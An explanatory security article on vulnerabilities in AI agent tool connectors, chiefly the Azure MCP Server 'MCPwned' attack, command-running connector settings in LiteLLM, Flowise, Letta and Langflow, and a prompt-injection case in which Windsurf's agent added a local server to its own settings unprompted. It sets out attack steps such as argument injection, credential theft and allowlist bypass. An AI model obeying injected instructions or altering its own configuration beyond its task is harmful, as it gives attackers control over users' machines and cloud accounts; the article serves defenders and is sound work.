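# How flaws in AI agent tool connectors lead to remote code execution and cloud tenant takeover

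## What a tool connector is and whose permissions it uses

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model work through a task in several steps and act on other computer systems. The model only produces text, so to query a database or start a virtual machine, the agent passes a request to a tool connector, software that turns the request into an action on the other system. The connector needs an account on that system. In a company, this is often a Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud account with permission to do much more than any single request requires. Anyone who takes over the connector can use that account. Researchers disclosed a series of flaws that allow such takeovers, mainly in 2026, and the worst let an attacker gain control of much of an organisation's cloud with a single request.

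Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents discover and call tools. Anthropic published it in November 2024 and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. A connector that uses MCP is called an MCP server, even when it is a small program on a laptop. Many other connectors do the same job without MCP. Low-code products such as Azure Logic Apps, which let people build workflows from ready-made blocks, have their own connectors. Managed agent platforms such as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Google's Dialogflow CX can run an agent and its tools inside the provider's cloud. For any of these, it is useful to ask who writes the arguments of a call and whose credentials the call uses.

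### One request, there and back

A user might type a harmless request, "list my storage accounts", into Visual Studio Code, a code editor. A storage account holds files and other data on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The editor connects to the Azure MCP Server, Microsoft's own connector for Azure, which had 276 tools across 57 Azure services according to Microsoft's *Announcing Azure MCP Server 2.0 Stable Release for Self-Hosted Agentic Cloud Automation* (2026).

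MCP divides the work among a host, a client and a server. The host is the application in front of the user, here the editor; it keeps the conversation and calls the model. For every server the host creates one client, a component that maintains the connection to that server alone. On connecting, the client can send a request named `tools/list`, and the server answers with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the parameters it accepts. The host gathers these lists from all its servers and puts them before the model, as the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains. Then the request goes round:

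1. The user chooses the words. No cloud credentials are in use yet.
2. The model picks a storage tool and writes the arguments, such as which subscription to look in (a subscription is the unit in which Azure groups and bills resources). The values can come from the prompt or from earlier conversation, according to Microsoft's *What are the Azure MCP Server tools?*. The model holds no cloud credentials.
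3. The host may ask the user to approve the call. The client then sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the model's arguments. If the server is remote and requires a login, the client adds a token, a temporary credential that identifies the caller to the server.
4. The server checks the arguments and calls Azure. Here cloud credentials come in for the first time, and the server supplies them. They may be the user's or the server's own.
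5. Azure checks whether the account behind those credentials may list storage accounts, and returns either the list or a "forbidden" error.
6. The server passes the list to the host, which adds it to the conversation, and the model writes the reply.

Azure checks the account's permissions but doesn't receive the user's prompt. The server receives little more, because the protocol keeps the full conversation with the host, a design principle listed in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). This protects the user's privacy if a server is untrustworthy, but it also means that even a trustworthy server can't check whether a call matches what the user wanted. The approval prompt is the natural place for that check, but it is optional in practice. The Model Context Protocol specification for tools recommends that a human be able to refuse a call ("SHOULD"), while it requires servers to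 validate inputs and control access ("MUST"). Developers still decide how to control access and whose permissions to use.

### Local and remote servers

A local server normally uses the stdio transport, named after the standard input and output channels. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the host launches the server as a child process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it over those channels. The host launches the server by running a command from the host's settings file, so that file deserves as much protection as any other list of commands the machine will run. In Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server concepts*, the command fetches and starts the latest version of the server package.

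*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a security survey of MCP servers on the internet, describes a stdio server as running under the local user's identity, with access to that user's files and environment, and as unreachable from remote networks. This is true of direct connections, but outside text can still reach the server through the model, which writes the arguments for tool calls. The user may also have broad permissions. By default, the Azure MCP Server uses the login from Azure's command-line tool or a managed identity, so if an administrator starts it on a laptop, it has an administrator's rights.

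A remote server is a web service that uses Streamable HTTP, has a fixed address and typically serves many clients. Padilla points out that anyone on the internet can list and call its tools unless its operator adds access controls. Callers once had to open a session first, but the revision that Model Context Protocol (2026) scheduled for 28 July removed this step, so a single self-contained request is now enough. (Padilla's description of the protocol still includes the old opening handshake.) The distinction between local and remote servers depends on transport rather than location. According to the AI Engineer site's summary of a 2025 conference talk by Den Delimarsky, MCP's authorisation rules, which later revisions changed, cover HTTP but not stdio. A server that listens over HTTP on a developer's laptop therefore counts as remote.

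### The account behind the connector

A tenant is one customer's separately administered space in a cloud service, with its own users, data and permissions. On Azure, a tenant is an instance of Microsoft Entra ID, the directory and sign-in service, and subscriptions attach to it. Microsoft describes each tenant as separate from all others. The nearest equivalent on AWS is an account.

The customer can give the connector an account in the tenant to act through, called the connector identity. On AWS this is an execution role. On Azure it is usually a managed identity, which Microsoft's *How managed identities for Azure resources work with Azure virtual machines* defines as a special type of service principal (an account for a program instead of a person). An administrator assigns roles to this identity, and the roles limit what the connector can do through it, no matter who is using the connector.

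Microsoft's examples set that limit in very different places. One of them, *Deploy a self-hosted remote Azure MCP Server*, has two editions. The edition for agents built in Microsoft Foundry lets the server read the properties and files of one storage account, while the Copilot Studio edition makes the server's identity a Reader of the whole subscription. A tutorial by Microsoft (2025) on running an MCP server in a Kubernetes cluster grants Contributor, a role that can create, change and delete resources, over an entire resource group. The tutorial warns that this grant is for demonstration only and may exceed what the server needs. Any of these identities could list a storage account within its scope, but they differ in blast radius, which is everything an attacker can read or change after compromising one component.

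A managed identity has no password for a developer to leak. The program instead gets temporary credentials for the machine's identity from the metadata service, an address reachable from inside a cloud machine. The connector requests a token from this address, the platform obtains one from Entra ID, and the connector presents it to the Azure service it is calling. According to Microsoft's instructions for virtual machines, any program on the machine that can make an HTTP call can use this interface. A command that an attacker has injected into the connector can therefore request a token just as the connector's own code can.

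Microsoft's *MCP01*, a guide to leaked secrets in MCP systems, calls MCP servers "high-privilege aggregation points" and recommends managed identity as the default for servers on Azure. This is good advice because it removes the password from the source code, where automated bots would find it, but it does not help once an attacker can run commands on the machine. At that point, only the roles assigned to the identity limit the damage.

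### One identity for everyone, or each caller's own

Suppose a contractor can see two storage accounts and the connector's identity can see two hundred. If the connector uses its own identity for every call, the contractor's harmless request to list storage accounts returns all two hundred names. *Update authentication and authorization-related documentation*, vukelich's proposed change to the Azure MCP Server's documentation, describes the risk that the caller is "elevated" to the server's level of access. An operator can still restrict who may call the server and which tools it offers, but Azure no longer applies the contractor's own access limits.

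On-behalf-of access avoids this by having the connector act with the calling user's permissions instead of its own. Fox (2026) also calls this delegation in *Using on-behalf-of flow for Entra-based MCP servers*. The user signs in, the agent forwards the user's token to the connector, and the connector exchanges it at Entra ID for a second token, also in the user's name, that is valid for the cloud service. Azure then applies the contractor's permissions and returns two accounts.

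The choice of credentials also affects whose identity the database logs. Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) traces a query under three set-ups. The database logs the stored username when the connector uses a stored username and password, the server when it uses a managed identity, and the person only when it uses on-behalf-of access. The connector's software also rejects any configuration that combines on-behalf-of access with response caching, which is sensible because a shared cache could serve one user's results to another.

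A remote connector needs two logins set up correctly: the caller's login to the connector (inbound) and the connector's login to the cloud service (outbound). In the Copilot Studio guide, users sign in to the connector with their own accounts, but all tool calls to Azure use the same managed identity, with its Reader role, for every user. The guide requires a setting called "On-behalf-of login", which applies to the inbound login and is easy to mistake for on-behalf-of access to Azure.

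On-behalf-of access has drawbacks. The proposed documentation change listed its risks as "None", but a reviewer objected that it is harder to set up, depends on how long user tokens last, and has limits when a request passes through several services. It also does not protect the user from a deceived agent, because an attacker who steers the model while an administrator is signed in gets the administrator's permissions.

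### How an attacker borrows those permissions

The problem is older than AI agents and takes its name from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which recalled an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users of a compiler there could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. That directory also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

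A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own permissions for a person who lacks them. In Hardy's view, the compiler's code had been correct until the engineers added the licence. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the licence, and no way to specify which one it meant to use for each file. Simple checks did not help, because a ban on writing to the directory would have blocked people entitled to write there, and a ban on writing to the billing file would have left other sensitive files open. The engineers first let programs switch between the two authorities, but this became unwieldy once some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it, so that users can hand over only access they already have.

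A connector with a shared identity is in the same position as the compiler, because the caller names a resource and the connector supplies the permission. On-behalf-of access resembles the engineers' first repair, because the connector explicitly uses the caller's authority. The MCP specification for tools also makes a point similar to Hardy's in its advice on handles, the identifiers a server issues so that later calls can refer to earlier work. Under that advice, a handle is "a name, not a capability", and a server that authenticates its callers should check their authorisation each time they present one.

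Agents make possible a method of attack that Tymshare's users did not have. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, lists documents, emails and the output of other tools among the places where this text can appear. The attacker then needs no account and no connection to the server. When the user asks for a summary of a document that contains the instructions, the model writes the arguments that the attacker wants. On-behalf-of access does not detect this, because the call comes from the user's session. If a remote server accepts calls from anyone, the attacker can skip the model and write the arguments directly.

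The effect of the arguments depends on the connector's code. In the confused-deputy case, the connector performs a normal operation on the wrong resource. Remote code execution (RCE) lets an attacker run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network, so the attacker is not limited to the operations that the tools offer. It can occur when a connector builds a system command from an argument without separating data from instructions.

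### Host, tenant and other people's tenants

Reports of connector flaws use "RCE", "takeover" and "cross-tenant" loosely, though the terms describe very different amounts of damage. An attacker who can run code on a host gets access to the connector's machine or container, including its files, its environment variables, the data passing through it, and usually any tokens it can obtain. The resulting damage can be serious or minimal. In the Foundry example, the server's identity can read one storage account.

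Taking over a tenant requires permissions over the whole tenant. The flaw in the Azure MCP Server mattered because it led from a tool call to an organisation's Azure credentials, but what an attacker can do with stolen credentials depends on the roles assigned to them. Contributor rights over a subscription would let an attacker alter or delete most of what the organisation runs there. They would not give control of the whole tenant, because the user directory has its own administrators. The Global Administrator, in Microsoft's words, "always has access to everything within the tenant". A report of "tenant takeover" should therefore name the role the attacker obtained, because a connector described only as "privileged" could have access to one resource group or to the whole company.

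An attacker who crosses into another customer's tenant breaks the separation that the cloud provider maintains between customers. This does not have to follow from the other two. For example, a flaw in a shared service might let an attacker read another customer's data without running any commands on a host. The victim may have configured everything correctly and assigned the narrowest roles. Narrow roles still reduce what the attacker finds, but only the provider can fix the flaw because it is in the provider's service.

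## The Azure MCP Server: from one tool call to an organisation's Azure credentials

On 26 March 2026, at the RSA security conference in San Francisco, Ariel Simon showed how an outsider could run code on the machine hosting Microsoft's Azure MCP Server and steal the server's credentials. Simon, a researcher at Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents, called the finding "MCPwned". Direct attacks over the network worked against versions from the spring and early summer of 2025, which Microsoft had replaced long before the talk. Almost every step used a feature that worked as its developers intended, and the main safeguard missing was a login.

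### What had to be in place

A server that a code editor starts over stdio has no network address, so Simon looked at servers that accept connections from other machines. At the time, these used Server-Sent Events (SSE), an MCP transport that Streamable HTTP has since replaced. Token Security's *MCPwned* (2026) describes a server that required no credentials, so anyone who could connect to it could list and call its tools.

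The server also used one identity for every caller, signing in to Entra ID with credentials stored on its own host. Simon reasoned that an identity serving developers, operations engineers and IT administrators "is probably over-privileged". This is a plausible guess rather than a measurement of how companies set up their servers.

The last condition was a tool named `azmcp-extension-az`. It ran the Azure CLI, Microsoft's command-line program for managing Azure, on the server's host with arguments that the caller supplied. The server had around 128 tools by July 2025, most of them for one specific operation, and the model fell back on this one when a user asked for something that no other tool could do. Archestra's *Azure MCP Server*, a copy of the project's documentation, lists "all Azure CLI functionality" as supported.

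Microsoft's *CHANGELOG* (2025) shows how some of these servers became reachable from outside. An SSE server running in Docker, which packages programs into isolated containers, at first accepted connections only from inside its own container. Microsoft treated this as a bug and, in version 0.0.21 on 22 May 2025, made the server listen on every address. The fix was reasonable, but the server still had no login, so an operator who opened the container's port to a network let everyone on that network use every tool.

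### From a download to running code

Simon wanted to run his own commands on the host, so he searched the server's source code for places where it starts another program, which led him to the Azure CLI tool. Command injection, in which an attacker adds a second command to the text in the hope that the host runs both, failed because the server always started the same program and passed the caller's text to it as arguments. The Azure CLI would have treated a second command as one more argument.

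But the caller still controlled all the arguments. This weakness is called argument injection, and it lets an attacker who can't choose the program still choose what it does. Simon therefore searched the Azure CLI's commands for one that would write a file on the host. He first tried commands that save their results to a file, but he could not fully control what most of them wrote. Then he found the ordinary command for downloading a file from Azure storage, which lets the caller choose the file's source, its destination and whether to overwrite an existing file.

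An attacker could put a script in their own storage account, create a signed link to it (a link that carries temporary permission to read the file) and have the server download it. The download therefore needed no role in the victim's tenant, and a server identity with almost no permissions could presumably have fetched the script too. Under Azure's access controls, this was an ordinary file read with a valid link. The damage came from writing the file to the host, where the only limit was what the account running the server could write to.

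Simon put the script where the operating system would run it automatically. If the server runs under an ordinary user account, an attacker can replace the scripts that run when that user logs in or opens a command shell. If it runs as an administrator, the attacker can also reach scheduled tasks and, on Windows, the system's own program files. An attacker who doesn't know the operating system or account can try each location in turn. Simon's test script recorded only the name of the account it was running under, which was enough to prove that the code ran.

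Token Security does not discuss one practical limit. A shell start-up script runs only when a person or an automated job opens a new shell, which could take a long time in a container that nobody logs in to. The administrator case is worse for the defender because scheduled tasks run without anyone logging in.

Once the code was running, the credentials were easy to take because the server kept them in environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. Microsoft's Docker instructions, as Archestra reproduces them, told operators to put a service principal's identifier and secret into a settings file, which Docker loaded into the container's environment. The secret was therefore in the environment before Microsoft's identity library used it. The library may well have handled credentials securely, as the same documentation assured readers it always did,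 but that did not protect the copy in the environment.

A stolen secret of this kind normally works from any machine until it expires or someone revokes it. A managed identity would have given the attacker only temporary tokens.

### Why Simon stopped using the model

The first working version of the attack used an agent. Simon asked it, in one plain sentence, to download a file with the Azure connector and save it to the start-up location. The model wrote the command, called the tool and reported that it had saved the file. Token Security does not name the model, and a more cautious one might have refused.

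Simon was also dissatisfied because the model was slow and sometimes responded differently to the same sentence, which made the attack fail. He recorded the network traffic between the agent's client and the server, worked out which messages mattered, and wrote a short script to send them directly. The script opened a session, requested the list of tools and called the one it needed, producing the request reliably without the model.

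This limits how far model-level safeguards can protect a connector. A model trained to refuse such requests would have stopped the first version but not the second. The same is true of prompt filters and the approval window in a code editor, because they belong to the host application, which the attacker's script replaces. In both versions the server received a well-formed call to a tool it offered, so only a check in the server or in front of it could have stopped both.

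Safeguards in the model are still useful against an attacker who cannot reach the server and must plant instructions in a document instead. Simon's experiment provides little evidence about that case because he typed the request himself.

Microsoft later made the server itself ask the user for confirmation before sensitive or destructive operations, according to *New Major Release*, its notes for version 2.0. The server uses elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a server send the client a question for the user to answer. This should help a user whose agent is about to do something unwanted. But an attacker's script is itself the client and could presumably answer yes, so the confirmation protects the server only if a login keeps such scripts out.

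### What Microsoft changed

According to Simon, Microsoft responded to his report by removing SSE and the Azure CLI tool. A few weeks later it released a version with Streamable HTTP, in which callers must log in and the server can use on-behalf-of access.

According to the changelog, the first of these changes came on 15 July 2025, more than eight months before the talk, when version 0.4.0 removed SSE and left stdio as the only transport. It is unclear whether Simon's report prompted the removal. The reason given in the changelog is that SSE was no longer part of the MCP specification, and the deprecation notice in the documentation refers to "security vulnerabilities and architectural limitations" of SSE in general. Token Security does not say when it reported the flaw to Microsoft. A sample link in its write-up is valid only from 11 August 2025, four weeks after SSE was removed, but Simon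 may have repeated the attack on an old version to illustrate it.

The Azure CLI tool seems to have remained after SSE was removed. Archestra's copy of the documentation, which dates from after 25 August 2025, still lists the tool alongside a notice of SSE's removal, though the documentation may have lagged behind the code. If the tool was still there, removing SSE closed the direct route over the network but left a route through the model until the tool was also removed. On a developer's laptop, a model that had read an attacker's instructions could in principle have made the same download, putting the developer's own files and Azure login at risk. Simon does not report testing this.

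Neither change reached every installation automatically. Many users start the server with a command that fetches the newest version each time, but according to the documentation, the Docker image does not update itself. A container from June 2025 therefore keeps the flaw until someone replaces the container, and containers are a common way to run a shared server.

Remote hosting became the main feature of version 2.0, which Microsoft released in stable form on 10 April 2026. The repaired server acts with the calling user's permissions only if the operator chooses that option, a condition missing from Token Security's description. Microsoft's *Azure MCP remote hosting templates* offers three ready-made deployments, and two of them still use a single managed identity for all callers. Microsoft recommends those two for organisations that want every user to have the same access. The login requirement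 blocks the anonymous caller in Simon's demonstration, but it does not stop an employee, or someone with an employee's stolen password, from acting through an identity with wider permissions than their own.

### How much of the tenant an attacker gets

Before the talk, Token Security (2026) said in a press release that stolen credentials could lead to "full Azure tenant compromise". The write-up likewise says that an attacker could use them to compromise the organisation's Azure and Entra ID tenant. Simon demonstrated only that he could run code on the host and read the server's credentials there. Any further access depends on the roles an administrator has assigned to the identity.

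A thief who obtained the Reader role from Microsoft's Copilot Studio template could look through the subscription's resources, which would help in planning further attacks, but could not change them. Even Contributor rights would not extend to the user directory. The template is newer than the flawed versions, so it does not show what roles operators assigned in 2025. Simon argues that a shared identity tends to collect permissions, which makes broad roles likely in some companies, but his argument is no basis for estimating how many.

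The Azure CLI tool already let any caller run Azure commands through the server, so running code on the host added less to an attacker's power over Azure than readers might assume from the headline. The server required no login, and callers shared its identity. If that identity had permission to delete virtual machines, an attacker could delete them without writing a file or stealing a secret.

Running code gave the attacker abilities that were mostly outside the server's normal operation. With a copy of the secret, the attacker could keep working from another machine after the operator had shut the server down, and the server's own logs would contain no record of it. The host might also be in a part of the company's network that the attacker could not otherwise reach. Because other employees' agents relied on the same server, the attacker could also send them false results. Simon suggests,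 but did not demonstrate, that these results might include instructions for the agents' models, which would make the compromised connector a source of prompt injection.

All of this requires network access to the server. If the server faces the internet, the attacker already has it. If the server is on an internal network, the attacker must first get inside, for instance through an infected laptop, and can then use the flaw to turn a minor intrusion into the theft of cloud credentials without needing a password. "Unauthenticated" is correct in both cases, although the second depends on an earlier intrusion.

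### The CVE numbers belong to other flaws

Security teams usually track a flaw by its CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue, and its CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. Token Security gives neither for Simon's finding. Several websites have confused his finding with three other flaws in Microsoft's MCP software that became public between 10 March and 2 April 2026.

PolicyLayer's *Azure MCP Server* presents Simon's attack as CVE-2026-26118. The official record, the CVE Program's *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), describes a different flaw, server-side request forgery (SSRF), which lets an attacker choose where a server sends its network requests. The attacker must already have some authorisation, whereas Simon needed none. The affected versions begin with 1.0.0, which Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October, three months after the removal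 of SSE. Microsoft's advisory credits one of its own employees, Daniel Santos. PolicyLayer noticed the mismatch over authorisation but attributed it to "classification ambiguity".

CVE-2026-32211 is easier to mistake for Simon's finding, because Microsoft published it a week after the talk and its one-line description is missing authentication in the Azure MCP Server. But the CVE Program's record, *Azure MCP Server Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists the affected product as Azure Web Apps and marks it as a service that only Microsoft hosts. Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) says that the company has already fixed the problem, that customers don't need to do anything, and that it published the number for transparency. It credits two other employees. CraftedSignal's *Azure MCP Server Missing Authentication Vulnerability (CVE-2026-32211)*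 (2026) nevertheless presents the flaw as a critical threat and provides two detection rules.

The severity of this flaw is disputed. Microsoft scored it 9.1, which assumes that an attacker could alter data as well as read it. The score in the US government's National Vulnerability Database is 7.5, which assumes that an attacker could only read data, as CIRCL's *Azure MCP Server Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records. The lower score fits better with Microsoft's own description, which mentions only information disclosure.

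The third flaw became public two days before Simon's talk. The Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Azure MCP AzureCliService Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a component called azure-cli-mcp used a caller's text in a system command without proper validation. Simon had tried this kind of command injection on the Azure MCP Server and failed. The entry of the same title in Vulners (2026), a vulnerability database, credits Alfredo Oliveira and David Fiser of Trend Research with finding the flaw. The flaw's score of 9.8 may explain why Dumbris (2026), in *MCPwned*, wrongly gives that score to Simon's finding. Dumbris also describes Simon's attack as starting with a poisoned tool definition, which is not part of Simon's account.

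| Finding | Type of flaw | Attacker needs | Affected software | CVSS score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPwned | Argument injection, with no login | Network access | Azure MCP Server with SSE, before 0.4.0 | None published | Token Security, Microsoft |
| CVE-2026-26118 | SSRF | Network access and low-level authorisation | Azure MCP Server 1.0.0 to before 1.0.2, and 2.0.0 betas 1 to 16 | 8.8 | CVE Program |
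| CVE-2026-32211 | Missing authentication | Network access | A service hosted by Microsoft | 9.1 (Microsoft) or 7.5 (National Vulnerability Database) | CVE Program, CIRCL |
| ZDI-26-226 | Command injection | Network access | azure-cli-mcp | 9.8 | Zero Day Initiative |

Microsoft does not appear to have assigned Simon's finding a CVE number since then, possibly in part because the flawed versions were a public preview. No CVE record crediting him had come to light by early December 2026. The confusion matters to security teams because a scanner that looks for CVE-2026-26118 checks for versions from 1.0.0 onwards, so it would miss an old container running version 0.3.2, which still has SSE. To deal with Simon's flaw, a team has to find Azure MCP Servers older than 0.4.0 that accept network connections and replace any secrets those servers held.

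## Agent platforms that run commands taken from their connector settings

In the attack on the Azure MCP Server, Simon could choose a program's arguments but not the program. Several platforms for building AI agents let outsiders choose the program as well. Their users could add local MCP servers through a form with a command field, and the platform ran whatever the field contained. OX Security, which sells software security tools, reported this in April 2026 and named more than a dozen affected products. One was Langflow, in which IBM disclosed two more critical flaws on 28 October.

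### Why a local server needs a command

A remote MCP server is already running when a client connects to it, but the host has to launch a local one. To do so, it needs the program's name, its arguments and any environment variables. The official Python software development kit (SDK), a library developers use to add MCP to their products, has a field for each of these, as Cantina shows from the SDK's source code. The command field can name any program on the machine.

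Running a command from the connector settings is harmless on a laptop as long as only the laptop's owner writes those settings, because the owner can already run any program there. On a web platform, a person fills in the settings through a browser on another machine, and the command runs on the platform's server. That person may have an ordinary user account or no account at all. The settings field then allows remote code execution, even though the kit works exactly as it does on the laptop.

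According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the kit starts the program first. If the program is an MCP server, the kit returns a connection to it. If not, the kit returns an error, but the command has already run.

It is hard to see how the kit could check that a program supports MCP before running it, because the only general way to find out is to start the program and send it a message. An earlier check would have to compare the command with a list of approved ones instead. Testing for MCP support would not reliably stop malicious programs anyway, since they could support it too. For defenders, running the program first matters mainly because it makes logs misleading. A failed connection to a new local server looks like a typing error but may be the only trace of a successful attack.

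### How outsiders reached the command field

OX sorts its attacks into four families, but two of its publications disagree about the fourth, so there are really five.

In the simplest attack, the attacker enters a command in the settings form. Some products, such as the Fay digital human framework, required no login. Bisheng, another agent platform, required one, but anyone could register. GPT Researcher often runs on the user's own machine, where an attacker can't reach the form directly. But according to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, a web page controlled by the attacker could still trigger the command when the user opened it.

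Two products, Flowise and Upsonic, accepted only a few named programs as a safeguard. This did not help much, because some of the permitted programs will run another program named in their arguments. OX put its command in the arguments and got past Flowise's filter in one step. Simon used the same technique, argument injection, against the Azure CLI.

Other products offered only remote servers on their web page, but the code behind it still accepted local ones. Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, had this flaw. OX logged in, asked the platform to test a remote server, and altered the outgoing request to describe a local server with a command, which then ran on Letta's production servers. DocsGPT had the same flaw, and OX reports that both companies have since fixed their hosted services.

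Attackers can reach coding assistants through prompt injection. OX had Windsurf, an AI code editor, read a web page with hidden instructions. The editor's agent added a new local server to its own settings file, and the editor started that server immediately without asking the user. The other assistants that OX tested, including Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, required at least one approval before the file changed, and their makers do not count an approved change as a vulnerability. OX fairly objects that users may approve the edit without knowing what it contains. But its announcement lists both Cursor and Windsurf under "zero-click" attacks, which contradicts its FAQ, where Windsurf is the only editor that needed no user action.

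OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists the distribution of malicious servers as its fourth family. OX submitted a trial entry to eleven public directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it. Malicious servers are a real problem, but they are closer to ordinary malware because the victim chooses to install them.

### LiteLLM and its connection test

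LiteLLM is a gateway through which a company's applications send requests to many language models. It can also connect those applications to MCP servers, and the command field in its connector settings specified how to start a local server.

LiteLLM (2026) says that exploiting the main flaw, CVE-2026-30623, requires a login. A user with permission to create MCP servers could enter any command, and the gateway passed it unchanged to the MCP kit. The command ran on the gateway's host with the permissions of the LiteLLM process. LiteLLM says the flaw also affected servers that the gateway reloaded from its configuration or database, so a saved malicious command could run again later.

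A related flaw made this one worse by letting people who weren't administrators run commands. Users could preview a new server before saving it, and the preview started the server to test it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the two preview functions accepted a complete configuration, including the command, from anyone with a valid API key, without checking the caller's role. The original flaw would have been fairly modest if only administrators could create servers, because they usually have a lot of power over the host already. But a company that uses LiteLLM as its gateway would normally give API keys to developers and applications, so a single leaked key could be enough to take over the host.

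LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7 with four changes, the first of which checks the command against a list of permitted programs. The preview functions also now require the administrator role. Safety's *LiteLLM* (2026) notes that saving a server already required it. The role check is probably more dependable than the list. Flowise also had a list of permitted programs, and such a list protects the host only if none of the programs on it can be used to start something else. For teams that can't upgrade yet, Safety recommends blocking both preview functions at the proxy in front of the gateway.

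INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) gives the main flaw a score of 9.8, which normally means that an attacker needs no account, but according to LiteLLM's own description, an attacker does need one. A team that ranks repairs by score alone would give this flaw the same priority as flaws that can be exploited without an account.

### What the download and server counts measure

OX says in its announcement that the flaw affects software with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total". The total is almost thirty times the number of public servers, but OX does not explain in the announcement where the other instances are or how it arrived at any of the three figures. It refers readers to a longer ebook for the complete findings.

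Downloads are a poor measure of exposure. A package registry counts every fetch, so one project whose automated tests reinstall the kit every day adds hundreds of downloads a year. Many downloads go to products that never start a local server, or that start one with a command fixed by the developer. OX's technical write-up calls using a fixed command "intended behavior" and passing on a user's text "bad practice". By OX's account, the kit alone does not make a product exploitable, because an outsider must also be able to reach the product and write the command.

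Some coverage omitted these conditions. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* says that anyone who has deployed an MCP-connected agent with the default stdio transport is exposed. That would include a developer whose editor starts one trusted server from a file that nobody else can change.

OX's smaller numbers are better evidence. It ran commands on six live platforms, which proves that the flaw was exploitable in real services. It also found 915 Langflow servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. OX does not report testing how many of these would have accepted its command, but they do run a product with a known vulnerability, which OX doesn't establish for the 200,000.

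### The dispute over who should fix it

OX blames the kits because it sees the behaviour as a design decision by Anthropic that every developer who builds on them unknowingly inherits. It proposed that developers set up the permitted commands in advance and let users pick from them, or that the kits refuse to run arbitrary commands until the developer switches on an option whose name makes the danger obvious.

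Anthropic declined. OX quotes only one word of its reply, "expected", and paraphrases Anthropic as saying that the way stdio starts programs is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking input. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* summarises Anthropic's technical argument, which is that cleaning the input would either break the transport or move the attack one layer down.

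The Flowise case supports that reasoning. Flowise checked the program's name, so the attack used the program's arguments instead. A filter in the kit would face the same difficulty, and it would have to work for every product, including those with good reasons to run unusual programs.

OX lists LangChain, FastMCP, NVIDIA and an Amazon Web Services project among those that, like Anthropic, rejected its reports. Some replied that their product exists to run users' code. Others said that they supply only the transport and that developers must secure what they build on it. A third group runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an attacker away from other users' data. OX accepts that sandboxes do this, but adds that an attacker could still use one to mine cryptocurrency or hide the origin of other traffic.

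ARMO, another security company, says OX's research is real but its target is arbitrary. Developer tools have run commands from project files for years, and ARMO argues that OX picked the one example "with Anthropic's name on it". The comparison fits code editors well but is weaker for LiteLLM or Langflow, where the settings come through a web form instead of a file on the developer's own disk.

The platforms therefore made the immediate mistake when they added a field that runs programs to a web page, and LiteLLM fixed the problem in its own product without any change to the kit. OX's warning option would not have protected a platform that wanted to let users choose any local server, because that platform would have switched the option on. But more than a dozen separate teams made much the same mistake, and an option with an alarming name, which Anthropic could have added with little effort,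 might have made some of them reconsider.

The MCP project gives a fuller statement of its position in its undated *Security Policy*, which warns that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants the server to run with fewer permissions has to isolate it themselves. The policy deals with malicious clients and servers, but does not directly address OX's case, in which a stranger writes the command and neither the client nor the server has to be malicious. Flaws that an attacker can reach through MCP's remote transports remain in scope, but a platform's settings form is not one of those transports.

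Cantina reports that the project's guidance treats setting up local servers as a code-execution risk and asks for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing. According to Model Context Protocol, the project's security group also lists the isolation of stdio processes as a topic it shares with the transports group. As of early December 2026, there was no known change to the official kits to restrict the command itself.

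### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents and workflows from visual blocks, and IBM handles its vulnerability reports. OX's attack on it in April needed two steps. Langflow's automatic login gave a session token to anyone who asked. With the token, an attacker could add a local MCP server whose command Langflow would run. OX reported this on 11 January 2026 and received its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

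The automatic login was meant for developers working alone. When it is on, Langflow signs every visitor in as a superuser, its most powerful account type, without asking for a password. Langflow's code includes a warning that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reported that it was nevertheless on by default up to and including version 1.12.8.

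IBM had already tried to fix the auto-login flaw. Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) reproduces IBM's July description of a login function that gave long-lived superuser tokens to anonymous callers in versions up to 1.10.0. In October IBM attributed one of the new flaws to an "incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) identifies this flaw as CVE-2026-93680 and explains that the earlier fixes shortened the life of the tokens but still let anonymous callers obtain them. The shorter life helps if someone steals an old token, but an attacker can still request a new one at any time.

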